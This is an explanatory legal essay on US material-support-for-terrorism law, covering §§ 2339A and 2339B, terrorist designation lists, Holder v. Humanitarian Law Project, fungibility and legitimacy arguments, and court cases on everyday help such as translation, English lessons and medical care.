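# Material support law and benign assistance to known bad actors

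## What does US law forbid, and what counts as benign assistance?

Under US federal law, it is a crime to provide material support for terrorism, which means giving money, goods or services to someone who is planning a terrorist offence or to a foreign group that the government has formally listed as terrorist. Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, a legal overview for Congress, ranks the two statutes that create the crime among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism laws. They cover bombs and false passports, but also a good deal of benign assistance, meaning help that is harmless in itself and that anyone might ask for, such as fixing an engine or translating a letter. AI models now do similar work for anyone who types a request, and a user may mention while asking for help that he belongs to a listed group.

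Both statutes are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code. Section 2339A forbids helping with a terrorist crime, while Section 2339B forbids helping a listed organisation, whatever the help is for.

### How a group gets on the list

The Secretary of State keeps that list. Under the designation law in the U.S. Code, the Secretary may name a group a foreign terrorist organisation (FTO) after making three findings. The group must be foreign, so a purely American group cannot be designated, however violent it is. It must engage in terrorism or "terrorist activity", or retain the capability and intent to do so. And its violence must threaten US nationals or US national security, which Congress defined to include the country's economic interests.

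To designate a group, the Secretary sends congressional leaders a classified notice, waits seven days and publishes the designation in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Section 2339B applies from publication. The group then has 30 days to challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, where the government may show the judges classified evidence that the group never sees. Later, the group may petition the Secretary for removal, at intervals of at least two years. The Secretary must also review each designation every five years, and Congress can cancel a designation by statute. Even after a group is removed, prosecutors can still charge people for what they did while it was on the list.

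The designation law bars a criminal defendant accused of helping a designated group from arguing at trial that the Secretary was wrong to designate it. Doyle found that courts have consistently rejected the objection that this bar denies due process.

The Congressional Research Service, in *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025), counted 81 designated organisations in September 2025, ranging from al-Qa'ida and Hamas to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The list has since grown. Verza (2026), in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, pointed out that the label used to be for groups that use violence for political ends. But in February 2025 the Trump administration began to apply it to drug cartels and gangs, and by 13 November 2026 Verza counted 22 such groups in Latin America and the Caribbean.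 The statute allows this because it defines both "terrorism", which requires a political motive, and "terrorist activity", a list of violent acts such as hijacking, hostage-taking and assassination, for most of which the motive is irrelevant.

This expansion makes benign assistance a much more common problem than it was when the typical listed group was a distant insurgency. Cartel members live among their customers, suppliers and neighbours, and a garage owner in Sinaloa may well know that a truck in for repair belongs to one of them.

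The U.S. Code treats designation as a foreign terrorist organisation (FTO) separately from listing as a blocked person. Blocked persons are the people and bodies on the sanctions list of the US Treasury, whose Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs and enforces sanctions. People and firms under US jurisdiction may not deal with them without permission. The main counterterrorism route onto that list is Executive Order 13224 of September 2001, and those whom officials name under it are Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs). The order can reach a "foreign organization, group, or person", so an individual can be a blocked person but never an FTO.

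In practice the lists overlap heavily. All 14 groups that the State Department made FTOs between January and September 2025 were also SDGTs, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a group can be an SDGT without being an FTO. The Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham lost its FTO designation in July 2025 and was still an SDGT two months later. In November 2026 the administration named one Guatemalan trafficking clan, Los Lorenzanas, an FTO and named two others, Los Huistas and Los Mendoza, only SDGTs. Both labels freeze assets, but the FTO label also exposes the group's helpers to prosecution for material support, as ABC News explained in *US declares three Guatemalan gangs to be terrorist groups, imposes sanctions* (2026). If one of the friendly local businesspeople Los Huistas has long relied on rents it a warehouse, he may face penalties under sanctions law, but he has not broken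 § 2339B.

### Help for a crime and help for a group

He could still break § 2339A, *Providing material support to terrorists*, which Congress passed in 1994. The recipient doesn't have to be on any list, and can be a lone bomber, an American militia or a Guatemalan clan. The government must prove that the defendant provided material support, or concealed its nature, location, source or ownership, knowing or intending that it would be used for one of several dozen crimes. These include bombing public places, destroying aircraft, taking hostages and killing federal officials. Helping to prepare the crime or hide the escape afterwards also counts, and the crime doesn't have to happen. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

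Under § 2339A, what the helper knows or intends can make an otherwise harmless act a crime. For example, it is a crime to lend a friend a van knowing that he will use it for a kidnapping.

Section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, does not require a link between the support and a specific crime, such as a kidnapping. Congress added it in 1996 after finding that foreign groups engaged in terrorism are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution makes that conduct easier. A House committee also reasoned that money is fungible, so paying for a group's clinic or school frees an equal sum that the group can spend on violence. Prosecutors therefore need to prove only that the defendant knowingly provided material support to a designated organisation and knew either that it was designated or that it engaged,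 or had engaged, in terrorism or terrorist activity.

The text does not support Doyle's description of groups known to engage in terrorism as a separate class of forbidden recipients, because subsection (g) limits "terrorist organization" to groups that the Secretary has designated. A person who knows of a group's violence can violate the law without knowing that the group is designated, but the group must still be designated.

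Under § 2339B, prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant wanted to further the group's violence. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it upheld the law as applied to people who wanted to teach two listed groups peaceful ways of pressing their claims. Oddly, § 2339B now carries a higher maximum sentence than § 2339A, even though it requires a less guilty state of mind. The maximum is 20 years, or life if someone dies. Congress set it at 10 years in 1996, then raised it to 15 in 2001 and 20 in 2015. Both sections allow fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence.

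Motive does matter at sentencing. For a § 2339B offender with almost no criminal record, Doyle gives a starting range of 63 to 78 months under the federal sentencing guidelines. If the offence was "calculated to influence or affect the conduct of government" by intimidation, or to retaliate against it, the guidelines add twelve levels of seriousness and treat the defendant as though he had the worst class of criminal record. A mechanic who fixed a cartel's trucks for the money could argue against that increase, but the same argument would not help him fight the conviction.

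The help does not have to arrive, because both sections punish attempts and conspiracies as severely as the finished offence. A conspiracy is complete once the parties agree, and an attempt counts even if the supposed terrorist was an undercover agent. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), which Doyle quotes, a federal appeals court held that an attempt under § 2339B need only aim at support for a terrorist organisation, "even benign support". This phrase is about as close as the law comes to a category of benign assistance, and the court used it to include such help in the crime.

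Section 2339B also applies to US nationals and permanent residents wherever they act, to foreigners who are later found in the United States, and to any offence that affects American commerce. The statute's "whoever" includes companies, but § 2339B does not require most businesses to find out who their customers are. Its only special duty falls on financial institutions, not on businesses such as garages, translation bureaus or software companies. A bank that learns it holds a designated organisation's money must retain the money and tell the Treasury.

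### What the statute counts as support

The two sections share a definition, which stands in § 2339A(b). Material support is "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". A list of examples follows:

- currency, monetary instruments, financial securities and financial services
- lodging, safehouses, facilities and transportation
- training, and expert advice or assistance
- false documentation or identification, and communications equipment
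- weapons, lethal substances and explosives
- personnel, meaning one or more individuals, who may include the helper himself

Until 2004, the law defined material support as a list of specific items. Congress then put a general phrase, "any property, tangible or intangible, or service," before the list, which made the items examples. The definition sets no minimum value, so a night's lodging counts as material support just as a crate of rifles does.

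Whether generic help is forbidden depends on how two of the items are defined. Teaching counts as "training" only if it aims to pass on "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". Advice or help counts as "expert" if it draws on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". Explaining how a petrol engine works looks like passing on general knowledge, while teaching someone to rebuild a carburettor looks like passing on a specific skill. Much everyday help falls somewhere in between. "Specialized" is also ambiguous, since it could mean knowledge that few people have or any knowledge that belongs to a technical field, however common. What a mechanic knows about spark plugs is technical, but it is also in owner's manuals, so it may be specialized only in the second sense.

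Help that is neither training nor expert advice may still be a "service". A mechanic who repairs an engine without explaining anything has given no training or advice, but he has done work for someone. How courts read "service" determines whether that general term overrides the specific limits on training and expert advice. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court read it to cover activity in concert with the group, but not independent activity. The limits on training and expert advice probably matter most when the help is only information, because the helper can argue that he passed on general knowledge and did no work for anyone.

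The definition has one exception, for "medicine or religious materials". Congress adopted this wording in 1996 to replace a broader exception, which, according to a note in the U.S. Code, covered humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in violations. The current exception does not cover food, water, blankets or tents, which are property but not medicine, and it does not mention doctors.

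Section 2339B(j) also bars prosecution for providing personnel, training or expert advice to a designated organisation if the Secretary of State has approved it with the Attorney General's agreement. A mediator who wanted to teach negotiation to such an organisation could apply for approval. The subsection doesn't cover goods or transport, so it wouldn't protect a charity delivering rice. The Secretary may not approve anything that could be used to carry out terrorist activity, which is a hard condition for any help to meet if one takes fungibility seriously.

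### Four variables and three requests

Cases of benign assistance differ in four respects, and each can change while the others stay fixed.

Section 2339B names the organisation as the recipient of the help. A request may come from the organisation's leaders, but it may also come from a member with a personal problem, his sister, or a shopkeeper in a town the group controls.

Another is what the help is: an object, a piece of work, a skill, or a fact that anyone can look up.

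The helper's knowledge also matters. He may know nothing about the person he is helping, or he may know that the person is a member of the group, or what the group has done in the past. If he knows of a planned attack and his help is for that attack, § 2339A applies whether or not the group is on the list of designated foreign terrorist organizations.

The last is coordination, meaning whether the helper acts with the group or on his own. Under § 2339B(h), a person counts as "personnel" only if he works under the group's direction or control, or helps to run it. People who act "entirely independently" to advance its goals do not count. Section 2339A has no such limit, and one federal court declined to read one into it.

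Three requests illustrate these variables. In the first, a man asks for help with a motorcycle that will not start, and the helper knows he belongs to a designated organisation. The helper could change the spark plug himself, talk the man through it over the phone, or hand him the manufacturer's manual. The man might ride the motorcycle to his job at a bakery or use it to carry messages for the group, and the helper may not know which.

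The second request is for a plan to deliver twenty tonnes of flour to a town under the group's control. The planner would work out how many lorries to hire, which road to take and the order of the stops, but would not handle the flour. Civilians will eat most of the bread, and fighters will eat some of it. The person asking could be from the group's welfare office or from a relief agency that merely has to pass the group's checkpoints.

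The third is translating a letter into English. The letter might be from a member to his landlord about a broken boiler, or from the group to a foreign ministry proposing talks. The translator contributes only his command of two languages, which counts as expertise in a courtroom, though it is common in border towns. He may be working at the group's request, or he may have found the letter in a newspaper and translated it because he thought people ought to read it.

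## Why did the Supreme Court uphold a ban on peaceful help?

The leading case on benign assistance began in 1998, when a group of Americans sued for the right to teach two designated organisations how to pursue their aims peacefully. They lost in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that Congress could make such teaching a crime, even if the teachers wanted to promote only peaceful activity.

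The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation with consultative status at the United Nations, sued with its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge. They wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had sought an independent Kurdish state in south-eastern Turkey since 1974. A Tamil physician and five Tamil non-profit groups wanted to help the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which had fought since 1976 for a separate state in Sri Lanka. The Secretary of State had designated both organisations in 1997.

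The trial court found that the PKK and the LTTE both did political and humanitarian work. Both groups had also killed many people. The State Department estimated that the PKK's insurgency had claimed more than 22,000 lives. The LTTE had assassinated a Sri Lankan president, and in 1996 its truck bomb at the Central Bank in Colombo killed 100 people and injured more than 1,400.

The plaintiffs proposed to help the PKK in three ways:

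- train its members to use humanitarian and international law to resolve disputes peacefully
- teach its members to petition the United Nations and similar bodies for relief
- engage in political advocacy for Kurds living in Turkey

They proposed to train LTTE members to claim tsunami aid from international bodies, to offer the group legal expertise in peace negotiations with the Sri Lankan government, and to advocate for Tamils in Sri Lanka. After the Sri Lankan army defeated the LTTE in 2009, the group could no longer claim aid or negotiate peace, so the Court did not rule on the first two proposals.

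The plaintiffs originally also wanted to give money and goods, but they dropped that claim. The Department of Justice's brief, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Proj./Humanitarian Law Proj. v. Holder*, records that they conceded Congress could ban "financial aid and non-speech support". The justices therefore considered only help that consists of words, and nobody in the case defended practical help such as repairing vehicles or driving lorries.

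### Intent and vagueness

The plaintiffs sued before anyone had charged them. The Court allowed the suit because they faced a credible threat of prosecution. The government had charged about 150 people under § 2339B and had not ruled out prosecuting the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs asked the Court to require proof, whenever the support consisted of speech, that the helper intended to further terrorism. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, refused because Congress had specified what a helper must know about the organisation. He noted that two neighbouring offences, § 2339A and a law on terrorist financing, refer to the support being used for violence, but § 2339B does not. He added that the same words could not require intent from a teacher but not from a donor. The plaintiffs relied on *Scales v. United States* (1961), which required such intent before the government could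 imprison a member of a group that advocated violent revolution. Roberts answered that § 2339B does not punish membership.

The plaintiffs also argued that the statute was too vague. A criminal law violates due process if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. The federal appeals court in California had agreed that "training", "service" and part of the definition of expert advice failed this test, partly because they could cover constitutionally protected speech. Roberts thought this confused vagueness with a separate objection, since a clear law can still forbid protected speech.

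Roberts tested the law for vagueness against the plaintiffs' own plans and found it clear. He reasoned that lessons in using international law impart a specific skill, that advice on petitioning the United Nations draws on specialised knowledge, and that the plaintiffs themselves had called their plans "training" and "expert advice". When they asked whether a geography course would count, he replied that they were not proposing to teach geography. All nine justices rejected the vagueness claim. But because the majority declined to consider the geography example, it gave little guidance on where general knowledge ends, which someone who wants to explain an engine to a PKK member would need to know.

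### Coordinated and independent speech

The plaintiffs worried that a prosecutor might treat campaigning for Kurdish rights as a "service" to the PKK. Roberts held that a service means work done in coordination with a group or at its direction. He cited dictionary definitions and the statute's wording, which forbids providing a service "to" an organisation. He also reasoned that Congress would not have exempted independent activity from the ban on "personnel" only to forbid it as a "service".

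An American may join the PKK, praise it in print and argue its cause before the United Nations, as long as he does so on his own initiative. If he coordinates the same speech with the PKK, he commits a crime. Similarly, a translator may put the group's open letter into English after finding it in a newspaper, but not if the group asks him to.

The Court did not say how much contact amounts to coordination. The plaintiffs had asked whether talking to any member would be enough or only talking to a leader, whether there had to be a contract, and what would happen if a go-between carried the messages. Roberts called these questions "entirely hypothetical" because the plaintiffs had not said how closely they would work with either group. *Humanitarian Law Project and the Supreme Court's Construction of Terrorism* (Said, 2011) objects that they had made at least one concrete proposal, to write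 and distribute publications supporting the PKK. This objection is only partly convincing, because the proposal specified what they would publish but not whether the PKK would be involved, which determined whether it was legal.

### How a lesson in law could lead to violence

The plaintiffs still had their strongest argument, that the First Amendment protects speech. The government replied that the statute regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, so the Court should apply the fairly lenient test it had used in 1968 to uphold a conviction for burning a draft card. Roberts rejected this because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said to the PKK. They could share general knowledge but not teach a specific skill. He therefore applied a more demanding standard, though Said notes that he never called it "strict scrutiny", the usual name for the most demanding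 test.

Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was a pressing aim, but they disagreed about whether banning this teaching served it. The Supreme Court described four ways peaceful help could lead to violence.

The Court reasoned that support "frees up other resources within the organization", which the organization can then spend on attacks. A House committee had made this fungibility argument in 1995 about goods and services as well as money.

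The Court reasoned that help from respectable outsiders gives a group legitimacy, which makes it easier for the group to survive, recruit and raise funds. The Department of Justice had made a similar point about "seemingly benign services (like legal advice or communications assistance)".

Turkey, a NATO ally, was fighting the PKK. Roberts expected it to "react sharply" if Americans gave the group even peaceful help, and he feared that this would strain relations and hurt cooperation against terrorism.

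The Court reasoned that a group might misuse the skills it was taught. The PKK might negotiate to buy time, recover from its losses and then attack again. A group that understood the international legal system might use that knowledge to "threaten, manipulate, and disrupt". A group that learned to petition the United Nations for relief might receive money.

One of these arguments can apply where another doesn't. A course that made the PKK less violent would still strain relations with Turkey, and a course that taught nothing of military use could still raise the group's standing.

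### The evidence and the deference

The majority relied mainly on an affidavit by Kenneth McKune, a State Department official. He stated that terrorist organisations keep no "firewalls" between their peaceful and violent work, that some had redirected charitable donations to buy arms, and that any material support was "highly likely" to benefit their terrorism in the end. Roberts added Congress's finding that any contribution to such groups facilitates their crimes. He also cited a book on Hamas, a brief on fundraising by the PKK, the LTTE and Hamas, and a history of the PKK that describes how the group suspended and later resumed its armed struggle.

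The most concrete example was a refugee camp in northern Iraq that, according to McKune, the United Nations refugee agency had to close after the PKK took control of it. Roberts thought that training in how to work with the United Nations "could readily have helped" the PKK use the camp as a base. He may have been right, but the PKK had taken over the camp without the plaintiffs' training.

None of this evidence measured what happens when outsiders teach law to an armed group. Roberts did not think the government had to measure it, or to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". He wrote that judges do not receive intelligence briefings, and that a law meant to prevent attacks must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

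He denied that the Court was giving up its role, saying it deferred only on the facts and still decided for itself what the First Amendment means. But the facts largely decided this case, because once the Court accepted that nearly all support ends up helping terrorism, it could easily conclude that the ban was necessary.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, noted that the plaintiffs wanted to talk about politics and lawful ways to achieve political ends, and that the First Amendment protects such speech more strongly than any other. People keep that protection even if the group they work with also commits crimes. During the Cold War, the Court accepted Congress's finding that the American Communist Party sought to overthrow the government by force if necessary, but still protected Americans who joined it to further only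 its lawful aims. Breyer therefore thought the government had to show how banning these particular lessons would prevent terrorism.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, did not think the government had shown that peaceful training would free up resources for violence. A group can spend donated money on weapons, but it was far from obvious that a lesson on petitioning the United Nations would free up anything for that purpose. In his affidavit, McKune referred to "funds", "financing" and "goods", none of which describes a class on human rights law.

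Breyer thought the legitimacy argument was too broad. Almost anything people say or do on behalf of a group may make it look more legitimate, including joining it and praising it in public, both of which the statute permits. Independent praise probably confers more legitimacy than coordinated praise, presumably because the audience knows the speaker isn't speaking for the group. So if legitimacy is the danger, the Court was wrong to draw the line between independent and coordinated support. The freedom to act independently was also useless to these plaintiffs, since they couldn't teach a class without making arrangements with the students.

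Breyer argued that people can misuse almost any knowledge, so if speculation about misuse were enough, the government could forbid the teaching of any subject whenever national security was at stake. He summed up the majority's view of negotiation as a fear that an opponent might only pretend to want peace, "so let's not teach him how to try". He also accused the majority of misreading "relief". The record showed that the plaintiffs meant recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not money.

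Breyer would have kept the statute but read it more narrowly. When the support was pure speech or association, he would have required proof that the helper intended to assist terrorism or knew that the help was significantly likely to do so. A helper who deliberately avoided finding out would also be guilty. Knowing that the help might make the group look more legitimate would not be enough. Breyer based this reading on the word "material", which can mean "of real importance", and he took it to cover only support that matters to the group's terrorism.

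Breyer's reading would have given little protection to most benign assistance. He accepted that "donations of money, food, or computer training" are fungible, and he gave computer programming as an example of a service that a group could divert. Someone who repaired a designated organisation's trucks or delivered flour to its welfare office would probably still be guilty, though someone who translated its proposal for peace talks might not be.

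### The majority's replies

Breyer had complained that the legitimacy argument has "no natural stopping place". Roberts replied that Congress had chosen one by limiting the law to help that people give in coordination with a group or at its direction. His reply does not explain why the harm should stop there, which was Breyer's point.

The line has a better defence than the one Roberts gave. A group can plan around help it has arranged, so coordinated help is more likely than independent help to replace something the group would have bought. The group can also exploit the relationship, for example by announcing that American lawyers advise it. Election law makes a similar distinction. Said points to *Citizens United* (2010), decided in the same term, in which the Court protected corporate advocacy for a candidate as long as the company acted independently.

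Roberts also answered the objection that nobody can turn a law class into weapons. He said it "misses the point", because support for a group's lawful activities helps the group attract the funds and goods that it needs for attacks. This may be true, but it is the legitimacy argument again, because the class would help the PKK by making it more attractive to donors rather than by saving it money. The case for banning help that consists of speech therefore depends mostly on the legitimacy argument.

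His reply on intent was stronger. Breyer's test closely resembles the one Congress wrote into § 2339A, and Congress used markedly different words in § 2339B. Breyer answered that courts should adopt any fairly possible reading that avoids a serious constitutional doubt. But in 2004, only six years earlier, Congress had defined the knowledge it required, and the definition covers only knowledge about the organisation, not about the effects of the help.

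Finally, Roberts accused the dissenters of looking only at the benefits of the training. He wrote that, by their logic, Congress could not have stopped Americans from training Japan's government in international dispute resolution during the Second World War. Said finds the comparison misleading because the United States was at war with Japan but has never been at war with the PKK.

### Putting numbers on fungibility

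A simple formula makes the argument about freed resources easier to judge. It is not a legal test, and the figures below are invented.

*Money diverted to violence = value of the help × chance that the group would have paid for it × share of the savings spent on violence*

Suppose a volunteer does $20,000 worth of repairs on a group's trucks. There is a 50% chance that the group would otherwise have paid a garage, and it puts 40% of any money it saves toward violence. The repairs have in effect contributed an expected $4,000 ($20,000 × 0.5 × 0.4) to the group's violence, even if the trucks carry only vegetables.

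| Help | Value ($000) | Chance the group would have paid | Share of savings spent on violence | Diverted ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck repairs | 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Fuel the group buys every week | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Course in international law | 20 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Supplies for a clinic whose budget the group keeps separate | 20 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Repair advice that is free online | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

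The result is nearly zero if any of the three factors is. A group that would never have paid for a course in international law saves almost nothing when it gets one free. Savings on a clinic do no harm if they stay in the clinic's budget, which is why McKune's claim about firewalls was so important. "Value" here means what the group would have had to pay elsewhere, so help it can easily get free has no value, however much effort the helper puts in.

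This last point fits the statute's exemption for general knowledge, since knowledge that everyone already has saves the group nothing. The Department of Justice explained that Congress singled out specialised knowledge because it is particularly likely to advance a group's goals.

The formula also shows that the official versions of the argument rest on large assumptions. The House committee's "equal sum" reaches terrorism in full only if the group would certainly have paid for the activity itself and spends all the money it saves on violence. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation* (2008), a civil case about donations to Hamas. The court imagined that Hamas budgets $2 million for terrorism and $2 million for social services, then receives $100,000 for the services. The judges wrote that "there is nothing to prevent" Hamas from moving $100,000 of its own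 money to terrorism. That is true, but it describes the worst case. Only $50,000 would go to terrorism if Hamas divided its savings in the same proportions as its budget, and nothing would if it could not have afforded the extra services without the donation.

The formula leaves out some ways that aid can cause harm. A group may steal the flour, tax the people who receive it, or drive the repaired truck to an attack. A low result also would not help a defendant, because prosecutors do not have to show that any money paid for violence.

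### Why legitimacy is a separate argument

The argument from legitimacy depends on whether other people learn of the help and think better of the group because of it, not on any of these numbers. Even if the PKK would never have paid for a course in international law, a photograph of a retired American judge teaching its officers could still impress donors and recruits.

The arguments about freeing up money and lending legitimacy tend to apply to different kinds of help. Repairing a group's trucks at night only saves it money, while teaching it to address the United Nations only improves its reputation. Neither argument applies to help that is both cheap and private. Translating a PKK member's letter to his landlord about a broken boiler, for example, frees a few dollars at most and does nothing for the group's reputation. The argument about allies hardly applies either, since Turkey is unlikely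 to learn of the letter. The majority's reasoning is weakest for this kind of help, but the statute makes no exception for it.

Contact with outsiders could also make a group less violent, for instance by strengthening members who prefer negotiation. In its teaching case *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the International Committee of the Red Cross asks students whether a better understanding of the refugee agency's role might have encouraged the PKK to respect the neutrality of the camp in Iraq. The justices could not have determined from the evidence before them which effect would be larger.

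### What critics say about the evidence

Wadie Said, a law professor, argues in *The Material Support Prosecution and Foreign Policy* (2011) that courts have accepted fungibility too easily. The idea sounds sensible in the abstract, he says, but prosecutors should have to show that humanitarian aid to a particular group frees resources for violence. He quotes David Cole, who found "not one word of testimony" about any terrorist organisation's finances in the legislative history of the ban. Neither man is neutral, since Cole represented the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* and Said once defended a man accused of material support. But anyone can check the legislative history, and Breyer had a similar complaint about the evidence in the case.

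The government had a chance to prove that aid frees money for violence when it prosecuted the Holy Land Foundation, formerly the largest Muslim charity in the United States. The foundation had sent aid to local Palestinian charities that prosecutors said Hamas controlled. Said recounts that the 2004 indictment accused the foundation of freeing up other funds for terrorist acts. At trial, however, prosecutors argued that the aid had won Hamas support among Palestinians. The first jury convicted nobody. In 2008, a second jury convicted all five men on trial on every charge, and they received sentences of 15 to 65 years.

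The government shifted from arguing that aid frees up a group's resources to arguing that it gives the group legitimacy. Roberts later made the same shift in his reply to Breyer. The aid may still have freed money. The law didn't require prosecutors to prove either effect, and they may have found it easier to show that aid makes a group popular.

Said suggests that prosecutors could offer evidence such as a bank account shared by the group and the charity, or group members who work for the charity. This would help to show that the charity belongs to the group. It would be less useful for showing whether the group would have paid for the food if the donors had not, and the fungibility argument depends on that. To find out, researchers would need to compare what armed groups spend on welfare in places that receive outside aid and in similar places that do not. McKune's affidavit cannot replace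 that comparison, because it reported that some groups had redirected charitable money, not that they had cut their own welfare spending in response to a gift. McKune also asserted that charity frees other funds, but neither the majority nor the dissent quotes a figure for how much.

In his article on the Court's decision, Said adds that the affidavit was twelve years old by the time the justices relied on it. Since McKune signed it, Turkey had captured the PKK's leader and Sri Lanka had defeated the LTTE. Said also doubts that evidence about Hamas can stand for all 49 groups then on the list, and complains that the majority supported its claims about legitimacy with sources about money. The complaint about legitimacy goes a little too far, because McKune also stated that some groups use their social and political wings to recruit people for attacks. That statement bears on legitimacy, though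 it does not show that a few lessons from Americans would bring in more recruits.

### What the Court left open

Roberts ended his discussion of speech by limiting the ruling to the particular help that these plaintiffs proposed. He warned that some future prosecution for speech might violate the First Amendment. He did not suggest that Congress could punish independent speech, even if the government proved that such speech benefits terrorists, or that Congress could extend the same ban to American organisations.

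The Court also left some questions about coordinated speech unanswered. It did not decide whether an American may help a designated organisation negotiate a peace agreement, because the LTTE's defeat had made the question moot. The government argued that a lawyer hired by such an organisation may not file a brief on its behalf, even in the Supreme Court, but the majority did not rule on this because the plaintiffs had not asked to file one.

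At the oral argument, Justice Sotomayor raised the example of teaching a terrorist group to play the harmonica. Elena Kagan, who argued for the government and later joined the Court, replied that "there are not a whole lot of people going around" teaching al-Qaeda the harmonica, as Said recounts. She was surely right, but Sotomayor's concern was how far Congress meant the ban to reach. Playing the harmonica is a specific skill, so the lesson appears to be "training" under the statute. The teacher could still claim First Amendment protection, and would have a better case than Fertig did, because it is hard to see how harmonica lessons could help the PKK buy time, raise money or mislead the United Nations.

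## Which everyday services have courts treated as support?

American courts have considered whether English lessons, a satellite television channel, a doctor's promise and three meals a day are material support for terrorists. They have usually decided that such help counts, though not always under the same law. Some of the helpers were defendants under § 2339B, while others were seeking asylum or challenging their detention at Guantánamo Bay. During the Second World War, prosecutors also charged people with treason for helping German agents in ordinary ways.

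| Proceeding | What the helper must have known or intended | Who must prove it | What the helper may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution under § 2339B | Knew that the group was designated or engaged in terrorism | Prosecutors, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies |
| Immigration bar | Knew, or should have known, that the act gave support | The applicant must disprove it once evidence suggests that the bar applies | Asylum |
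| Wartime detention | Belonged to an enemy force or purposefully supported it | The government, as more likely than not | Freedom while the fighting lasts |
| Treason | Meant to betray the United States | Prosecutors, with two witnesses to the same act | Freedom or life |

A judge who refuses a cook asylum has therefore not decided that prosecutors could convict the cook. The criminal cases are also an imperfect guide, because most of the defendants had done something more alarming as well, such as looking for a training camp or swearing loyalty to Osama bin Laden. It is hard to know how courts would have treated the everyday help alone.

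### Translation

In 2004 Tarek Mehanna, an American from Sudbury, Massachusetts, flew to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp, found none and went home. The next year he began translating Arabic material, some of it from al-Qa'ida, into English and posting it on a website for al-Qa'ida sympathisers. Prosecutors charged him over both the trip and the translations, which they called a "service" to al-Qa'ida. A jury convicted him on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to 210 months in prison.

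In *United States v. Mehanna* (2013), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the convictions without deciding whether the translations were a crime. The jury had returned a general verdict, which does not specify the facts it rests on. Such a verdict stands if the trial judge explained the law correctly and the evidence supports at least one of the prosecution's theories. The evidence about the trip to Yemen was enough, so the judges did not need to rule on the translations. They accepted that the translations might have been constitutionally protected if nothing showed coordination with al-Qa'ida.

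The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal group, supported Mehanna's appeal. Its summary, *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)*, describes his work as translating a religious text and subtitling a publicly available video, and says no listed group requested or received either. If that is right, Mehanna acted independently of al-Qa'ida, and the statute did not cover his translations. Many people had expected the case to set an important precedent on free speech, but Just Security explained that it did not because the court left the translations out of its decision.

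The ruling did settle one point about coordination. Mehanna's lawyers wanted the jury told that a helper must have a "direct connection" to the group and work directly with it, but the First Circuit said the law requires no direct link. This partly answers a question Chief Justice Roberts had left open, about what happens when a go-between carries the messages. A translator who receives the group's requests through a cousin may still be coordinating with it. Whether the contact goes far enough is a question of fact for each jury.

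In *United States v. Wright* (2019), the First Circuit threw out a conviction for conspiring to support the Islamic State (ISIS) because the trial judge had wrongly defined "coordination". In April 2026, the federal appeals court in New York ruled in the case of Akayed Ullah, who had set off a bomb in the city's subway "on behalf of the Islamic State". Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe that ruling as a limit on one of terrorism prosecutors' main tools.

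### English lessons

Prosecutors said that Mohamed Warsame taught English at an al-Qa'ida clinic in Kandahar, partly so that the nurses could read medicine labels. They charged this as "training". Warsame argued that the word was too vague for him to have known that the lessons were illegal.

In March 2008, in *United States v. Warsame*, Judge John Tunheim of the federal district court in Minnesota refused to dismiss a material support charge against a man accused of teaching English to nurses at a clinic. The nurses looked after men from nearby training camps, and Tunheim reasoned that the lessons would "likely speed the healing and eventual return" of militants to those camps. But he held that teaching English at the clinic was not enough by itself, and that prosecutors would have to prove at trial that the nurses had used their English to treat al-Qa'ida members. If Warsame had taught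 patients English so that they could teach the Koran in it, the lessons would have had "no direct connection" with military or terrorist activity, and the statute would have been too vague to punish him.

This ruling leaves more room for benign assistance than the other rulings in criminal cases, and probably more than the law now allows. Judge Tunheim relied on the lower courts in *Humanitarian Law Project* to conclude that a teacher with a wholly lawful aim would probably be unsure whether the ban applied to him. The Supreme Court rejected that view two years later. An English teacher could still argue that basic English is general knowledge, but could no longer rely on the lessons having nothing to do with violence.

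No jury considered the lessons, because Warsame pleaded guilty to conspiring to provide personnel, training and currency, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges. The Department of Justice's *Minneapolis Man Pleads Guilty* adds that he had trained at two al-Qa'ida camps and met bin Laden. His sentence was 92 months, according to the International Crimes Database's *US. v. Warsame*. The "currency" was money he had sent to an al-Qa'ida associate to repay the cost of his journey home to Canada. Tunheim had no doubt that the statute covered this payment, so even repaying a debt can be material support.

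### Medical care

Rafiq Sabir, an emergency physician from New York, worked at a military hospital in Riyadh. On a visit home in May 2005, he met an undercover FBI agent whom he believed to be an al-Qa'ida recruiter. Sabir agreed to treat wounded fighters in Saudi Arabia who could not go to a hospital without risking arrest. He gave the agent his telephone numbers in code and swore an oath of allegiance to al-Qa'ida. He was arrested eight days later, before he had treated anyone. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years.

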